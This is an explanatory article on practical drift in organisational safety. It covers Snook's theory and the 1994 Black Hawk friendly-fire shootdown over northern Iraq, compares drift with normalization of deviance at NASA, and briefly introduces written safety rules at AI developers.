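# Practical drift: how local practice departs from written safety rules, and what this could mean for AI developers

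## What practical drift is and how to recognize it

Practical drift is, in Scott Snook's definition, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behavior, coined the term in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board.

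French ergonomists were already distinguishing prescribed work from actual work in 1955, before the term "practical drift" existed, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of this research for safety engineers. People who write procedures cannot foresee every situation, so the people doing the job adjust. Some adjustments are necessary to get the job done, and others just save effort. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how pressure for cheaper and easier work pushes practice toward the limit of safety. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Snook built his book around this idea without crediting Rasmussen. Snook's version covers what other groups go on believing after one group changes its practice, which matters a great deal wherever several groups share one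 rule.

Suppose a school has a rule about food allergies. Every morning the secretary uses the register and forms from parents to list the children with allergies who will eat lunch that day. The kitchen cooks special meals for the children on the list and the standard meal for everyone else. Compiling the list takes half an hour and the names hardly ever change, so on days when no parent has phoned, the secretary starts reprinting the previous day's list, which the computer marks with the new date. By spring she compiles it only on Mondays, and by the next autumn only at the start of each month. No child gets a wrong meal in that time, because the same children are eating. Then a girl with a nut allergy joins the school on the ninth of the month. Her form is in a tray in the office, but her name is not on the list. The cook has a list with that day's date on it and serves her the standard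 meal.

The cook followed the rule exactly, and the secretary had a year of correct lunches behind her. What the secretary actually did each morning is the office's local practice, meaning the way one unit does its daily work whatever the written rule requires. (A unit here can be a team, a shift, a department or a whole branch of an army.)

Organizations write some rules to protect the person who follows them. A cook who stops wearing gloves at the oven may burn her own hands. The allergy rule instead helps people coordinate, because it lets the cook know what the secretary has done without asking her. Units in a large organization often work in different buildings or at different hours and may never meet, so they can't check with each other every time. A shared rule lets each unit predict what the others will do. Such rules matter most in organizations where one team's task succeeds only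 if another team has already done its own part correctly, which Bisbey (2014) describes in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, an undergraduate thesis in psychology.

When one unit stops following a rule of this kind without telling the others, they can no longer predict what it will do, and they don't know that they can't. This can leave them worse off than having no rule. Without a list, the cook would ask every child at the counter about allergies, but she doesn't ask because she has one. Each unit can also be wrong about the other at the same time. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in a trade magazine for safety managers, relays Snook's remark that people who have bent the rules to suit their own work still assume that everyone outside their group follows the original ones. Perhaps the cook used to question new children at the counter, as the rule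 also required, and stopped because the list was always right. The secretary may have been counting on those questions.

### Loose and tight coupling

The secretary's shortcut did no harm for a year because, on an ordinary day, the lunch went the same whether she compiled the list or reprinted it. Organizational researchers describe this in terms of coupling. Two units are loosely coupled when the actions of one barely affect the other at that moment, and tightly coupled when they affect it at once. ISHN explains that tightly coupled units have no slack between them to absorb a mistake. The organizational theorist Karl Weick brought the term into his field in a 1976 paper about schools and universities, and later described loose coupling as influence that is occasional, slight, indirect and delayed.

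Coupling can change within a morning. The office and the kitchen went from loosely coupled on the eighth of the month to tightly coupled on the ninth, when the new girl stood in the lunch queue, though nobody in either room had done anything differently. Coupling can also be loose and tight at once. In *Loose Coupling*, a look back at his 1976 paper, Weick (1988) wrote that researchers had moved toward seeing organizations this way because their parts connect along several dimensions. The school's office and kitchen might depend on each other every day for meal numbers but almost never for allergy information.

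*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes at length how the term "coupling" has been used. Its main target is the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled, and sorted whole industries on that basis. The paper objects that he defined coupling only vaguely, while engineers distinguish coupling in time, control, data and structure. Perrow himself admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Explanations of drift can become circular in the same way if we declare after an accident that the units involved must have been tightly coupled. A claim about coupling is useful only if it names the two units, the action that connects them and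 when it does so.

Their counterexample is air traffic control, which other researchers had offered as a tightly coupled system with very few accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limited and controlled the handoff of aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. This suggests that loose coupling can itself depend on a shared rule. If controllers in one sector gradually changed how they handed over aircraft without those in the next sector knowing, some of that protection would be lost before anyone noticed.

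### Four tests for drift

Snook's one-line definition would fit a carpenter who works alone and stops reading the manual. Drift that harms other people requires further conditions, which this reference sets out as four tests. The tests are based on Snook's idea, but the arrangement is this reference's own.

1. Several units rely on a written rule. There has to be a text, and at least two units have to plan their work around it. An unwritten custom gives no fixed point from which to measure a departure.
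2. One unit's practice left the rule by steps. In the school the steps are daily, weekly and monthly compiling. None of them was large compared with the one before.
3. The new practice worked and raised no alarm. Each uneventful day makes the original rule look less necessary, and newcomers learn the job from colleagues rather than from the text.
4. Other units still acted on the written rule. The cook served the standard meal to everyone whose name was not on the list, which made sense only if the secretary had compiled it that morning.

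The fourth test is the most useful for separating dangerous drift from ordinary adaptation. *Rasmussen and practical drift* presents two serious objections to treating every departure from procedure as a step toward an accident. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker holds that as many departures may come before safe outcomes as before accidents. An investigator who looks for departures after an accident will therefore find them, and may blame them for something they did not cause. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and says that drift is normally a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Both are good objections to ending an investigation once a broken rule is found. They have less force against the fourth test, because it depends on a mistaken belief in another unit, and a mistaken belief about an allergy list is a hazard even if the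 shortcut that led to it was sensible.

The tests are hard to apply because the second and third require a history of routine work, and people seldom keep records of work that goes well. The evidence is also selective. Bisbey wrote in 2014 that practical drift had received almost no direct empirical study and that everything researchers knew about it came from looking back at accidents. Such evidence can show how drift led to a disaster, but not how often drift happens without anyone getting hurt.

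### Four things that resemble drift

Suppose the secretary had reprinted the old list once, on a morning when she was ill, and had gone back to compiling it the next day. The new girl could have come to the same harm, but this would be a single violation, which fails the second test because no new practice formed. The first step of a drift looks the same as a single violation on the day it happens, so an observer can distinguish them only by what people do in the following weeks.

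An open amendment changes the rule itself. The head teacher might decide that a monthly list is enough, write that down and tell the kitchen, and the cook would then know to ask about new pupils. Practice has moved just as far from the original text, but nobody is acting on the old version any more, so the fourth test fails. This holds only if everyone who relies on the rule hears of the change. For a unit that hasn't heard, an official change is as dangerous as drift. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) reports that in the 1994 shootdown the helicopters had an official exception to the rule that fighters sweep the area first, and the fighter pilots had not heard of it.

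Deliberate evasion is harder to distinguish from drift, because it can also proceed by small steps and raise no alarm. Someone who wants to be rid of a rule may decide on the end state and approach it in stages small enough for opponents to miss. Drift has no such plan, though the people involved may know they are breaking a rule. Snook writes that they do so when the rules do not fit the situation. Bisbey calls drift unintended, which is fair if it describes the gap that builds up between practice and procedure rather than each shortcut. Concealment counts against drift. If the secretary had altered dates by hand so that the cook would not find out, she would have caused the kitchen's silence, and the third test would offer no reassurance.

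The fourth lookalike is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group that sees a warning sign, explains it and comes to accept it as normal. The term is more widely used than practical drift, and writers often use the two together. Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The joints of the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets contained rubber seals called O-rings. The designers intended the joints to suffer no damage, but engineers found damage after 14 of the 24 flights before the accident. They examined the seals, recorded the erosion and tried remedies, including a heat-resistant putty that Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes. The shuttle kept returning safely, and managers approved further flights with formal waivers. The seals failed completely on the day of Challenger's last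 launch, which was unusually cold.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how a sign as visible as O-ring erosion stopped alarming NASA's engineers. Sometimes the signals were mixed. When a flight with erosion was followed by one with less or none, the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because the damage arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. In time the erosion became routine, and its regular appearance seemed to confirm that the machine was behaving as predicted. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, Vaughan writes, and the staff took comfort from having followed all the rules. Before each launch, project engineers assessed the risk and sent their conclusions up through a four-level review. The senior reviewers depended on those engineers for their information, and they approved the flights.

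The NASA engineers saw a warning sign in the damaged seals and argued themselves into accepting it, largely through the official procedure. The school secretary had no such warning, because every lunch she heard about had gone well, and the cook saw a list with the right date on it every morning. Drift can happen without a warning sign because each unit sees only its own work, and that work succeeds. This affects how a newcomer could discover the problem. At NASA, a newcomer who asked which known problems the agency had agreed to live with would have received a thick file. The same question at the school would have revealed nothing, and the newcomer would have had to watch the secretary work and then ask the cook what she believed the secretary was doing.

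Practical drift and normalization of deviance can occur in the same organization, and NASA's senior reviewers, like the cook, relied on work they could not easily check. *Rasmussen and practical drift* treats practical drift as the more general concept and discusses both accidents under one heading. The terms are still worth keeping apart, because a record of accepted anomalies is evidence of normalization of deviance but does little to show whether one unit was relying on a rule that another had stopped following.

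### Written safety rules at AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI models also have written safety rules. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and which safeguards it will apply if a model has them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run by the developer or an outside group before or during the model's use. For example, evaluators might give a model a set of computer-security exercises and count how many it solves. Under the framework, a model that does well enough on a dangerous task is supposed to get stronger safeguards. The people who run the evaluations, the engineers who build the safeguards and the managers who decide on a release may all belong to different teams.

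## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

In the spring of 1991, just after the Gulf War, the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish revolt in northern Iraq, and more than half a million Kurds fled their homes. The United States and 12 other countries sent military units to bring them relief and then to protect them, in a mission called Operation Provide Comfort. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel and kept the Iraqi army out of a smaller security zone inside that no-fly zone. By 1994, the mission's crews had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

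GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the office that audits the US government for Congress, describes the different jobs the Army and the Air Force did there. Air Force fighters based at Incirlik in Turkey patrolled the no-fly zone. Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies for the Military Coordination Center, a liaison office in the Iraqi town of Zakhu, near the Turkish border. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, circled over Turkey. Its enroute controller handled aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone, and its zone controller handled aircraft inside. The AWACS also carried a command officer (officially the "Airborne Command Element"), who monitored operations for the director of air operations on the ground.

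All crews had to read the Airspace Control Order, two volumes of rules for flying in the operation. A daily schedule, the Air Tasking Order, listed flying times and identification codes.

### The morning of 14 April

The AWACS took off first, with a crew that had arrived in Turkey three days before, Eflein writes in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*. Two Black Hawks left their Turkish base 46 minutes after it, and their pilots radioed the AWACS when they crossed into Iraq. They landed at Zakhu to collect passengers. Most helicopter flights stayed close to the border, but this one was going deeper into the zone so that the coordination center's new commander could meet Kurdish and UN officials in the towns of Irbil and Salah ad Din.

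Leveson and colleagues reconstruct what the controllers knew. Half an hour after landing, the helicopter pilots reported that they were leaving Zakhu for "Lima", the code name for their destination. The enroute controller did not know which town that was, did not look it up, and assumed the helicopters would stay near the border. As they flew into the mountains, their radar returns faded, and the letter H that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the controllers' screens. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the lost symbol. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

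Two F-15 fighters entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters, to search it for hostile aircraft before the rest of the day's flights arrived. Within two minutes, the lead pilot's radar picked up something flying low and slowly. He queried it electronically, got no valid reply and reported it to the AWACS, where a controller answered that he had no radar contact at that location. The pilot then tried a more secure signal and got a friendly reply for about a second, then none for the next four or five seconds. When he called the AWACS again, a controller said that he had radar returns at that location but did not mention that they might come from friendly aircraft.

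The pilots flew past the helicopters to look at them. The lead pilot saw them for three or four seconds, and his wingman, who was farther away, saw them for two or three. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them look like Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew with weapons mounted in the same place. The lead pilot checked a book of silhouettes, decided that the helicopters were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS that they were engaging, and each pilot fired one missile. The missiles killed 15 Americans and 11 British, French, Turkish and Kurdish passengers.

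A recording from the AWACS shows that its equipment began receiving friendly identification signals from the Black Hawks about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals became more frequent over the next three minutes and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to distinguish them. No controller warned the fighter pilots. The command officer heard the pilots say they were going to identify the helicopters by eye, but he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and did not expect them to fire so soon.

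### Six rules and what people did with them

The Airspace Control Order barred all allied aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The Army helicopters had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, and no one had told the F-15 pilots or the AWACS crews about it. On a short flight across the border, a helicopter spent little time where the fighters were searching, but the flight to Irbil went through the middle of that area. The F-15 pilots had good reason to think they were the first to enter the zone, because almost everyone they dealt with had told them there were no friendly helicopters in it.

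A fighter's equipment can send a radio query to another aircraft, and a transponder on that aircraft replies automatically with a code. The system has several modes, including Mode I, a general signal with 32 possible codes; Mode II, which gives each aircraft its own code; and Mode IV, which is encrypted and the most trustworthy. On 14 April, aircraft used Mode I code 42 over Turkey and had to switch to 52 in the no-fly zone. The Black Hawks stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever told them it was wrong. The helicopter crews didn't know about the second code, and the fighter pilots expected every friendly aircraft in the zone to use it. Staying on 42 was an established local practice, but the record doesn't show when it began or whether the detachment had ever used 52 and gradually stopped. The practice therefore meets the fourth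 test for drift more clearly than the second.

The F-15 pilots had also departed from the written rules. The Airspace Control Order named Modes II and IV as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft, but the lead pilot's preflight briefing specified Modes I and IV. The Black Hawks were transmitting the correct Mode II codes, so a query in that mode might have identified them.

Aircraft entering the zone also had to change radio frequency, but the helicopters stayed on the enroute frequency and so did not hear what the fighters and the AWACS said about them. Leveson and colleagues give two explanations that do not fit together well. One is that the Black Hawk pilots did not know they had to change. The other is that the enroute frequency was a safety measure, which is how the commander of the operation testified that his staff had presented it to him. The fighters had new radios that resisted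 jamming and the helicopters did not. The Airspace Control Order listed several other types of aircraft with old radios for which F-15 pilots were to switch to an ordinary setting, but it did not list the Black Hawk, so the F-15 and Black Hawk crews could not have talked to each other even on the same frequency. Helicopter pilots later testified that in October 1993 they had complained that fighters locked radar onto them too often, and had argued that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios after the shootdown.

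When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the enroute controller normally handed it over to the zone controller. He kept control of helicopters himself, so on 14 April the zone controller did not know the Black Hawks were there. Of all the gaps between rule and practice, this is the one Leveson and colleagues come closest to describing as drift. They suggest that AWACS crews found it inefficient to hand over a helicopter twice when it would spend only a few minutes inside the border, and that the shortcut gradually became normal. It worked until a helicopter flew deep into the zone. However, they write that this "probably" happened, and they cite no earlier crews or dates. They also report no written procedure for handing over helicopters, and say crews adapted the one for airplanes as best they could. The first test requires a written rule that several units rely on, and here the text was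 at best a general division of labor between two controllers.

The daily Air Tasking Order could have warned the F-15 pilots before they took off. It listed flying times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the Black Hawks, because the Army planned its flights from day to day. The coordination center sent the air staff a weekly schedule, but it was too vague to plan with. The center's daily reports came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for getting them to the air staff. The F-16 pilots had the helicopters' schedule because the head of their squadron had made a special effort to get it, knowing that F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. F-15s never flew those low missions, and the head of their squadron had not asked for the schedule. The commander of the whole operation flew F-16s, saw the helicopter times at F-16 briefings, and assumed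 that every squadron received them. He also flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and the AWACS seemed to him to be following those flights properly.

A senior general at US European Command still made this assumption a few hours after the accident. He told reporters that the crews of all the aircraft should have coordinated their flight plans and radio frequencies at a meeting the day before, and that it was safe to assume they had held it because it was routine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*. By then, the helicopter detachment had sent nobody to the air staff's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. According to an encyclopedia article, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the coordination center's commander telephoned an officer named O'Brien on the evening of 13 April to tell him about the flight. Neither O'Brien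 nor his staff appear to have told the AWACS or F-15 units.

The rules of engagement governed when a pilot could fire. The operation's commander had made them cautious to slow down any confrontation, and because aircraft from several countries shared the airspace. Briefings simplified the rules, so some pilots did not know that they had to allow for mistakes in identification, an Iraqi pilot who wanted to defect, or a lost crew in distress. Their superiors still assumed that pilots understood the full version.

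The Airspace Control Order also required any crew intercepting an unidentified aircraft to tell the command officer as soon as possible, but the F-15 pilots spoke only to the controllers. The command officer expected pilots to ask him for guidance and was surprised when they fired without doing so. An Air Force lawyer told GAO that by 1994 the operation had deteriorated so far that reporting to the command officer "may not have been common practice". If that account is right, this closely matches practical drift, because pilots had stopped making the reports that the command officer still expected.

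But there had been a warning about a week before the shootdown, when F-15 pilots chasing an Iraqi aircraft ignored a command officer's repeated calls to break off. The officer had worked out that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap. Afterwards the director of air operations told the F-15 detachment's representative that the command officer's word was final and that crews had to follow the written order. Officials said that every fighter pilot in the operation knew about this, but GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the F-15 squadron, had been at the meeting.

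Leveson and colleagues write that the F-15 pilots did not seem to understand the reporting rule. GAO's evidence suggests otherwise: records showed that both pilots had read it, and officials blamed poor discipline and a rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and the operation's commander thought the lead pilot had hurried for that reason. The commander's view of the motive is opinion, but the evidence that the pilots knew the rule is fairly strong. A group that still ignores a rule a week after a reprimand is violating it knowingly, and its practice no longer meets the third test.

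### A plan written for a different operation

For its first months, the operation had someone assigned to keep the coordination center and the air staff informed about each other. The operations plan of 20 July 1991 set out the chain of command and each organization's responsibilities. The force in northern Iraq then included a ground battalion. On 14 September 1991, Eflein writes, European Command ordered the battalion to withdraw, closed the ground headquarters and increased the air forces. The operation, which had begun with emergency aid, now consisted mainly of deterring Iraq from the air. A few Army helicopters stayed with the coordination center.

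According to Leveson and colleagues, the commanders reorganized the task force to suit its new mission but did not update the plan. They also abolished the coordinating post without replacing it. Eflein treats the July plan as having lapsed when the September order came out, but on her account too, the plan on file described an organization that no longer existed. For the next two years and seven months, the air staff directed the helicopters' movements in the zone on paper, but in practice the coordination center ran its own flights, and neither headquarters asked for detailed information about them. The president of the Air Force's accident board said so in his formal opinion, which GAO reprinted.

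The Black Hawk crews used the wrong code although the rule about codes still suited the job. The operations plan, however, had not been updated when the job changed. A careful newcomer who read it in 1994 would have wrongly believed that somebody was coordinating Army and Air Force flights. Eflein argues that military operations short of war usually change their purpose as they go on, so commanders need to review the rules periodically.

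The F-15 squadron also had weak ties to headquarters. The operation's commander had no experienced F-15 pilot on his staff and suspected that nobody was supervising the detachment closely. He asked for one several times, but his superior replied that he could not spare one. After the shootdown, an F-15 pilot joined the staff, and one official told GAO that this "paid big dividends".

### Crews who came for a month

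Most of the people who flew in the operation were there on temporary duty. AWACS crews lived and trained in Oklahoma and went to Turkey for about 30 days at a time. Almost all the controllers on duty on 14 April had served over northern Iraq before, but it was their first day working as a team. They were supposed to have two full simulator sessions together before leaving but had only one, which some of them missed. The simulator used old maps and an old version of the rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft left out the Black Hawks. The officer in charge of the crew had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified under Air Force regulations.

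Steady turnover makes it hard for anyone to notice drift. A controller who stays for 30 days learns whatever the last crew was doing and leaves before the next change, while one who stayed for two years might have seen a practice change and remembered why the old one existed. The Air Force was also short of crews. It had 28 at the time of the shootdown, and by August 1996 it had 40 and had cut the number of days a year each crew spent away from home.

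The operation's leaders knew that training in Oklahoma lagged behind the way crews worked over Iraq, so they sent experienced staff or instructors with each new AWACS crew on its first mission to answer questions and explain how people actually did things in the zone. This "shadow crew" was on board on 14 April, but one member was taking a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read a book and napped.

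If the shadow crew had been beside the controllers, they might have explained what "Lima" meant or reminded someone to mention the helicopters to the fighters. But their job was to teach local practice, and the local practice for handovers was itself dangerous. An experienced controller would probably have told the newcomers that the enroute controller kept control of the helicopters. Leveson and colleagues also found that nobody had properly specified how shadow crews should instruct new ones. The leaders had relied on conversation to close the gap between the written rules and daily work, so newcomers learned the differences without anyone having to decide whether those differences were safe.

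### What the investigators disagree about

The Secretary of Defense ordered an investigation on the day of the shootdown. An Air Force board heard 137 witnesses in six weeks. Its president attributed the deaths to a chain of events that began when the task force failed to give its components clear guidance and ended when the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them.

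The armed forces then investigated 14 officers. A court-martial acquitted the AWACS senior director. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counseling, and three received no penalty. In 1995, after a congressional hearing, the head of the Air Force disqualified both pilots from flying for three years. The threat of prosecution made the testimony less reliable. Leveson and colleagues point out that the pilots' explanations a week after the shootdown differed significantly from their first ones, and that the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder.

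GAO interviewed more than 160 people for its review of the board's work. It accepted the board's chain of events but corrected several facts, including the effect of the wrong Mode I code. The board's president had concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I reply because the Black Hawks were using 42 instead of 52. An Air Force task force later went through the settings that the lead pilot said he had used. On at least two of his attempts, his display should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The best-known broken rule of the case may therefore have made no difference to what the pilots saw. (Leveson and colleagues report this finding as one about Mode IV, but GAO's text applies it to Modes I and II.)

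Nobody has explained why Mode IV failed. On the day of the shootdown the lead pilot said that his first query had brought a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later he told the board that it had lasted only a second, and he put it down to a fault in the system. The board's president listed five possible causes:

- both pilots selected the wrong mode;
- the fighters' equipment misread the signals;
- the Army crews had loaded the wrong code in both helicopters;
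- the two helicopters' replies garbled each other because they were flying close together;
- mountains blocked the signal.

The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the board's report supported the suggestion about the Army crews. Tests a few days after the shootdown showed that the wingman's equipment could not display Mode IV signals from a test set, but laboratories later took apart the parts from both fighters and found no fault that would have mattered. The crash and fire had destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other had been switched on, but investigators could not establish whether it had been fully working. GAO could not explain the failure either. An account that blames the shootdown on human practice alone leaves out a safeguard that may have failed for technical reasons.

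The board also cited testimony that the command officer had no power to make decisions, but the air commander who gave it had left the post several days before the shootdown. GAO found that better-placed witnesses had told the board the opposite, and that the Airspace Control Order allowed the command officer to stop fighters from engaging. The missing report about the helicopters would therefore have given someone outside the cockpit a chance to stop the attack. GAO still thought it difficult to say whether the report would have changed the outcome, because the command officer already knew about the intercept and had not intervened.

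Accounts also differ on whether the AWACS crew's silence was unusual. Leveson and colleagues say the normal procedure was for the crew to learn of helicopter flights by radio and tell other aircraft, and that the crew failed to follow it on 14 April. But the board's president wrote that AWACS crews did not routinely monitor the helicopters or tell other aircraft about them. If he was right, the crew that morning did what other crews had been doing, and fighter pilots had not routinely been getting these warnings.

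Leveson and colleagues also disagree with Snook about why the enroute controller did not hand the helicopters over to the zone controller. Snook attributes this to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two. Leveson and colleagues reply that the enroute controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. They concede that the controllers might have talked more about nearby aircraft in their usual seats, but neither would necessarily have mentioned the Black Hawks. If Leveson and colleagues are right about the normal practice, the controllers would have departed from the rule just as much with a working terminal.

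## Snook's four-stage explanation of the shootdown

The investigations found more than 130 separate mistakes, according to an Air Combat Command official cited by Leveson and colleagues. Snook argued that everyone involved had behaved much as organizational theory would predict, and concluded that the shootdown was a normal accident in a highly reliable organization. That description combines two schools of research that usually disagree, Perrow's and that of researchers who study organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. Those researchers' usual examples include aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting teams, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011).

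The theory in the sixth chapter of *Friendly Fire* suggests how one organization could fit both descriptions. Its units may hardly affect each other for years, then depend on each other completely for a few minutes.

### Two distinctions and four stages

The theory combines the distinction between loose and tight coupling with a distinction between acting by rule and acting by task. Someone who acts by rule does a step because the procedure requires it, even when the step achieves nothing visible, while someone who acts by task does what the job in front of them seems to need. The school secretary acted by rule when she compiled the allergy list every morning, and by task when she reprinted the previous list because no parent had phoned. Acting by task often takes more knowledge of the work than acting by rule, so it isn't the same as carelessness.

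Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, and an organization passes through them in order.

| Stage | Coupling between units | What guides people | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Yes |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | No |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Yes |
| Failed | Tight | The task | No |

Bisbey explains that a stage is stable when people act in a way that suits how much their units depend on each other. Units that depend closely on each other need common rules, while units that barely affect each other can manage with their own methods. People coordinate more than the day's work requires in the engineered stage and too little in the failed stage.

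### One handover through the four stages

One example is the rule that the enroute controller hands an aircraft over to the zone controller when it enters the no-fly zone. In the designed stage, the people writing such a rule plan for the worst day, when fighters and other aircraft might meet in the same part of the sky and one controller would need to know about both. On paper the two controllers are tightly coupled, because the zone controller can do his job only if the enroute controller has already done his. Bisbey adds that rule writers tend to put in too much rather than too little, since nobody wants the blame for an accident that happened under a lax rule.

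In the engineered stage, the rule goes into daily use, where the worst case rarely occurs. A helicopter crosses the border, flies a few miles to Zakhu and lands. To follow the rule, the enroute controller would have to pass it to his colleague, tell its pilots to change frequency, and take it back soon afterwards. Controllers later testified that this did not seem worth doing for a few minutes' flight, according to Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Snook suggests that controllers were also reluctant to push helicopter pilots onto the zone frequency because military aviators value keeping radio talk to a minimum. People notice the effort of following the rule every day but don't see its benefit. This becomes more obvious to them the longer they do the job, and the strain pushes them into the next stage.

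In the applied stage, the enroute controller keeps control of the helicopters instead of handing them over. The new practice suits ordinary days, so nobody feels pressure to change it, and each day without an incident makes it more of a habit. By 1994 the AWACS crews were neglecting more than the handover. Their commander testified that nobody had specific responsibility for monitoring helicopters in the zone. Another controller recalled that when the crew arrived in Turkey, an instructor told them about the helicopters: "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

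An organization moves from the applied stage to the failed stage when an event suddenly makes its units depend on each other, even if no one inside changes anything. On 14 April, the helicopters' long flight beyond Zakhu was dangerous because it coincided with the fighters' first search of the zone. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that Black Hawks had often flown that far during the previous three years. F-15s and helicopters normally flew at different altitudes, which kept them apart, and the book lists a breach of altitude restrictions among the fighter pilots' errors. Once the fighters came down to look, their pilots urgently needed information that only the enroute controller had.

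The zone controller could not supply it because he had never spoken to the Black Hawks. He was on his first tour with the operation and had qualified only two months earlier. AWACS guidance at the time suggested giving that position to the least experienced controller. This fits Bisbey's account of the fourth stage, in which people need the original procedure most when they are least used to carrying it out. An organization may also pass through this stage unharmed. Helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking radar onto them, and they may have been describing earlier encounters of this kind that ended without a shot.

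There is good evidence for the last two stages of this sequence, but the first two are a reconstruction and may not have happened. *Engineering a Safer World* states that the formal procedures required a handover when an aircraft entered the zone, but the enroute controller testified that these procedures applied only to fighters. "We generally have no set procedures for any of the ..." he said. Snook also found no written procedures for controlling helicopters. However, a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, quotes an AWACS manual that required crews to record helicopters' positions in Iraq every two minutes. The public parts of the accident report do not mention the special logbook that these records would have involved. If the enroute controller was right, no crew ever followed a rule for handing over helicopters, and the handling of helicopters began in the applied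 stage.

### Why redesign starts the cycle again

After an accident, an organization usually returns to the designed stage by writing more rules. After the shootdown, AWACS controllers had to control every flight in the no-fly zone, keep all of its airspace under radar surveillance, and help keep aircraft apart, with helicopters expressly included. They also had to periodically broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to all aircraft. Helicopter pilots had to use the zone's frequency and code, and every aircraft had to pass a Mode IV check before entering.

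Each of these rules would have helped on 14 April. But investigators study the day when the units depended on each other most, and the resulting rules add work every day. Bisbey describes the response as overcorrection because it widens the gap between what procedures require and what daily work requires, which started the drift. Crews seem especially likely to stop broadcasting helicopter positions, because on most days no fighter would be near a helicopter, and the broadcasts would take up radio time among people who try to say as little as possible. This is a prediction from the theory, since no available account shows whether crews kept up the broadcasts.

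Some remedies depend less on people repeating a step that seems pointless. The Black Hawks got radios that could communicate with the fighters, and these stay in the aircraft even during quiet periods. Bisbey recommends that procedures should not make teams rely on each other where the work doesn't require it. Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow for considering only extra safeguards, which add complexity, when engineers can also simplify a system or reduce the coupling between its parts. They point out that air traffic control reserves different parts of the airspace for different kinds of aircraft. A corridor reserved for helicopters would have protected the Black Hawks even if no controller mentioned them, but only as long as fighter pilots stayed out of it.

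### Why each unit trusted the written rule

Snook remarks that people who bend a rule still expect other units to follow it. Over northern Iraq this expectation was mostly reasonable, even if it sounds inconsistent. An AWACS controller knew his own shortcut and the reason for it, but he could not see how the Army planned its flights, and the written rules were the best description he had. His experience also gave him no reason to doubt that other units followed the rules, because a false belief about another unit has no consequences while the two are loosely coupled.

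The helicopter pilots relied on the written system when they announced their route. Since the start of the operation, code names had stood for real places so that eavesdroppers could not work out where a flight was going. On 14 April the pilots reported that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", which told the AWACS their destination in the proper form. They evidently believed that the controllers used the code. But at the senior director's court-martial, his lawyers could not find one AWACS crew member at the Oklahoma base who could testify to ever having used it. The enroute controller did not look for the card that explained the code until after the shootdown, and he had to search the aircraft for it.

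Headquarters may also have been relying on those messages, since the accident board found that the AWACS normally relayed the helicopters' routes to other aircraft. A controller who could not decode "Lima" could not tell a fighter pilot where the helicopters were going. One neglected code disabled both the tracking of the helicopters and the warning to other pilots, though both safeguards still appeared intact to the people who depended on them.

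The missing handover misled people in a similar way. Under the written rule, the zone controller would expect to hear about any aircraft that entered his area, so if he heard nothing, he could conclude that nothing had entered. Once the enroute controller kept control of the helicopters instead of handing them over, the zone controller heard nothing even when two helicopters were in the zone. People still took silence to mean that the zone was empty, as they had learned to do under the rule.

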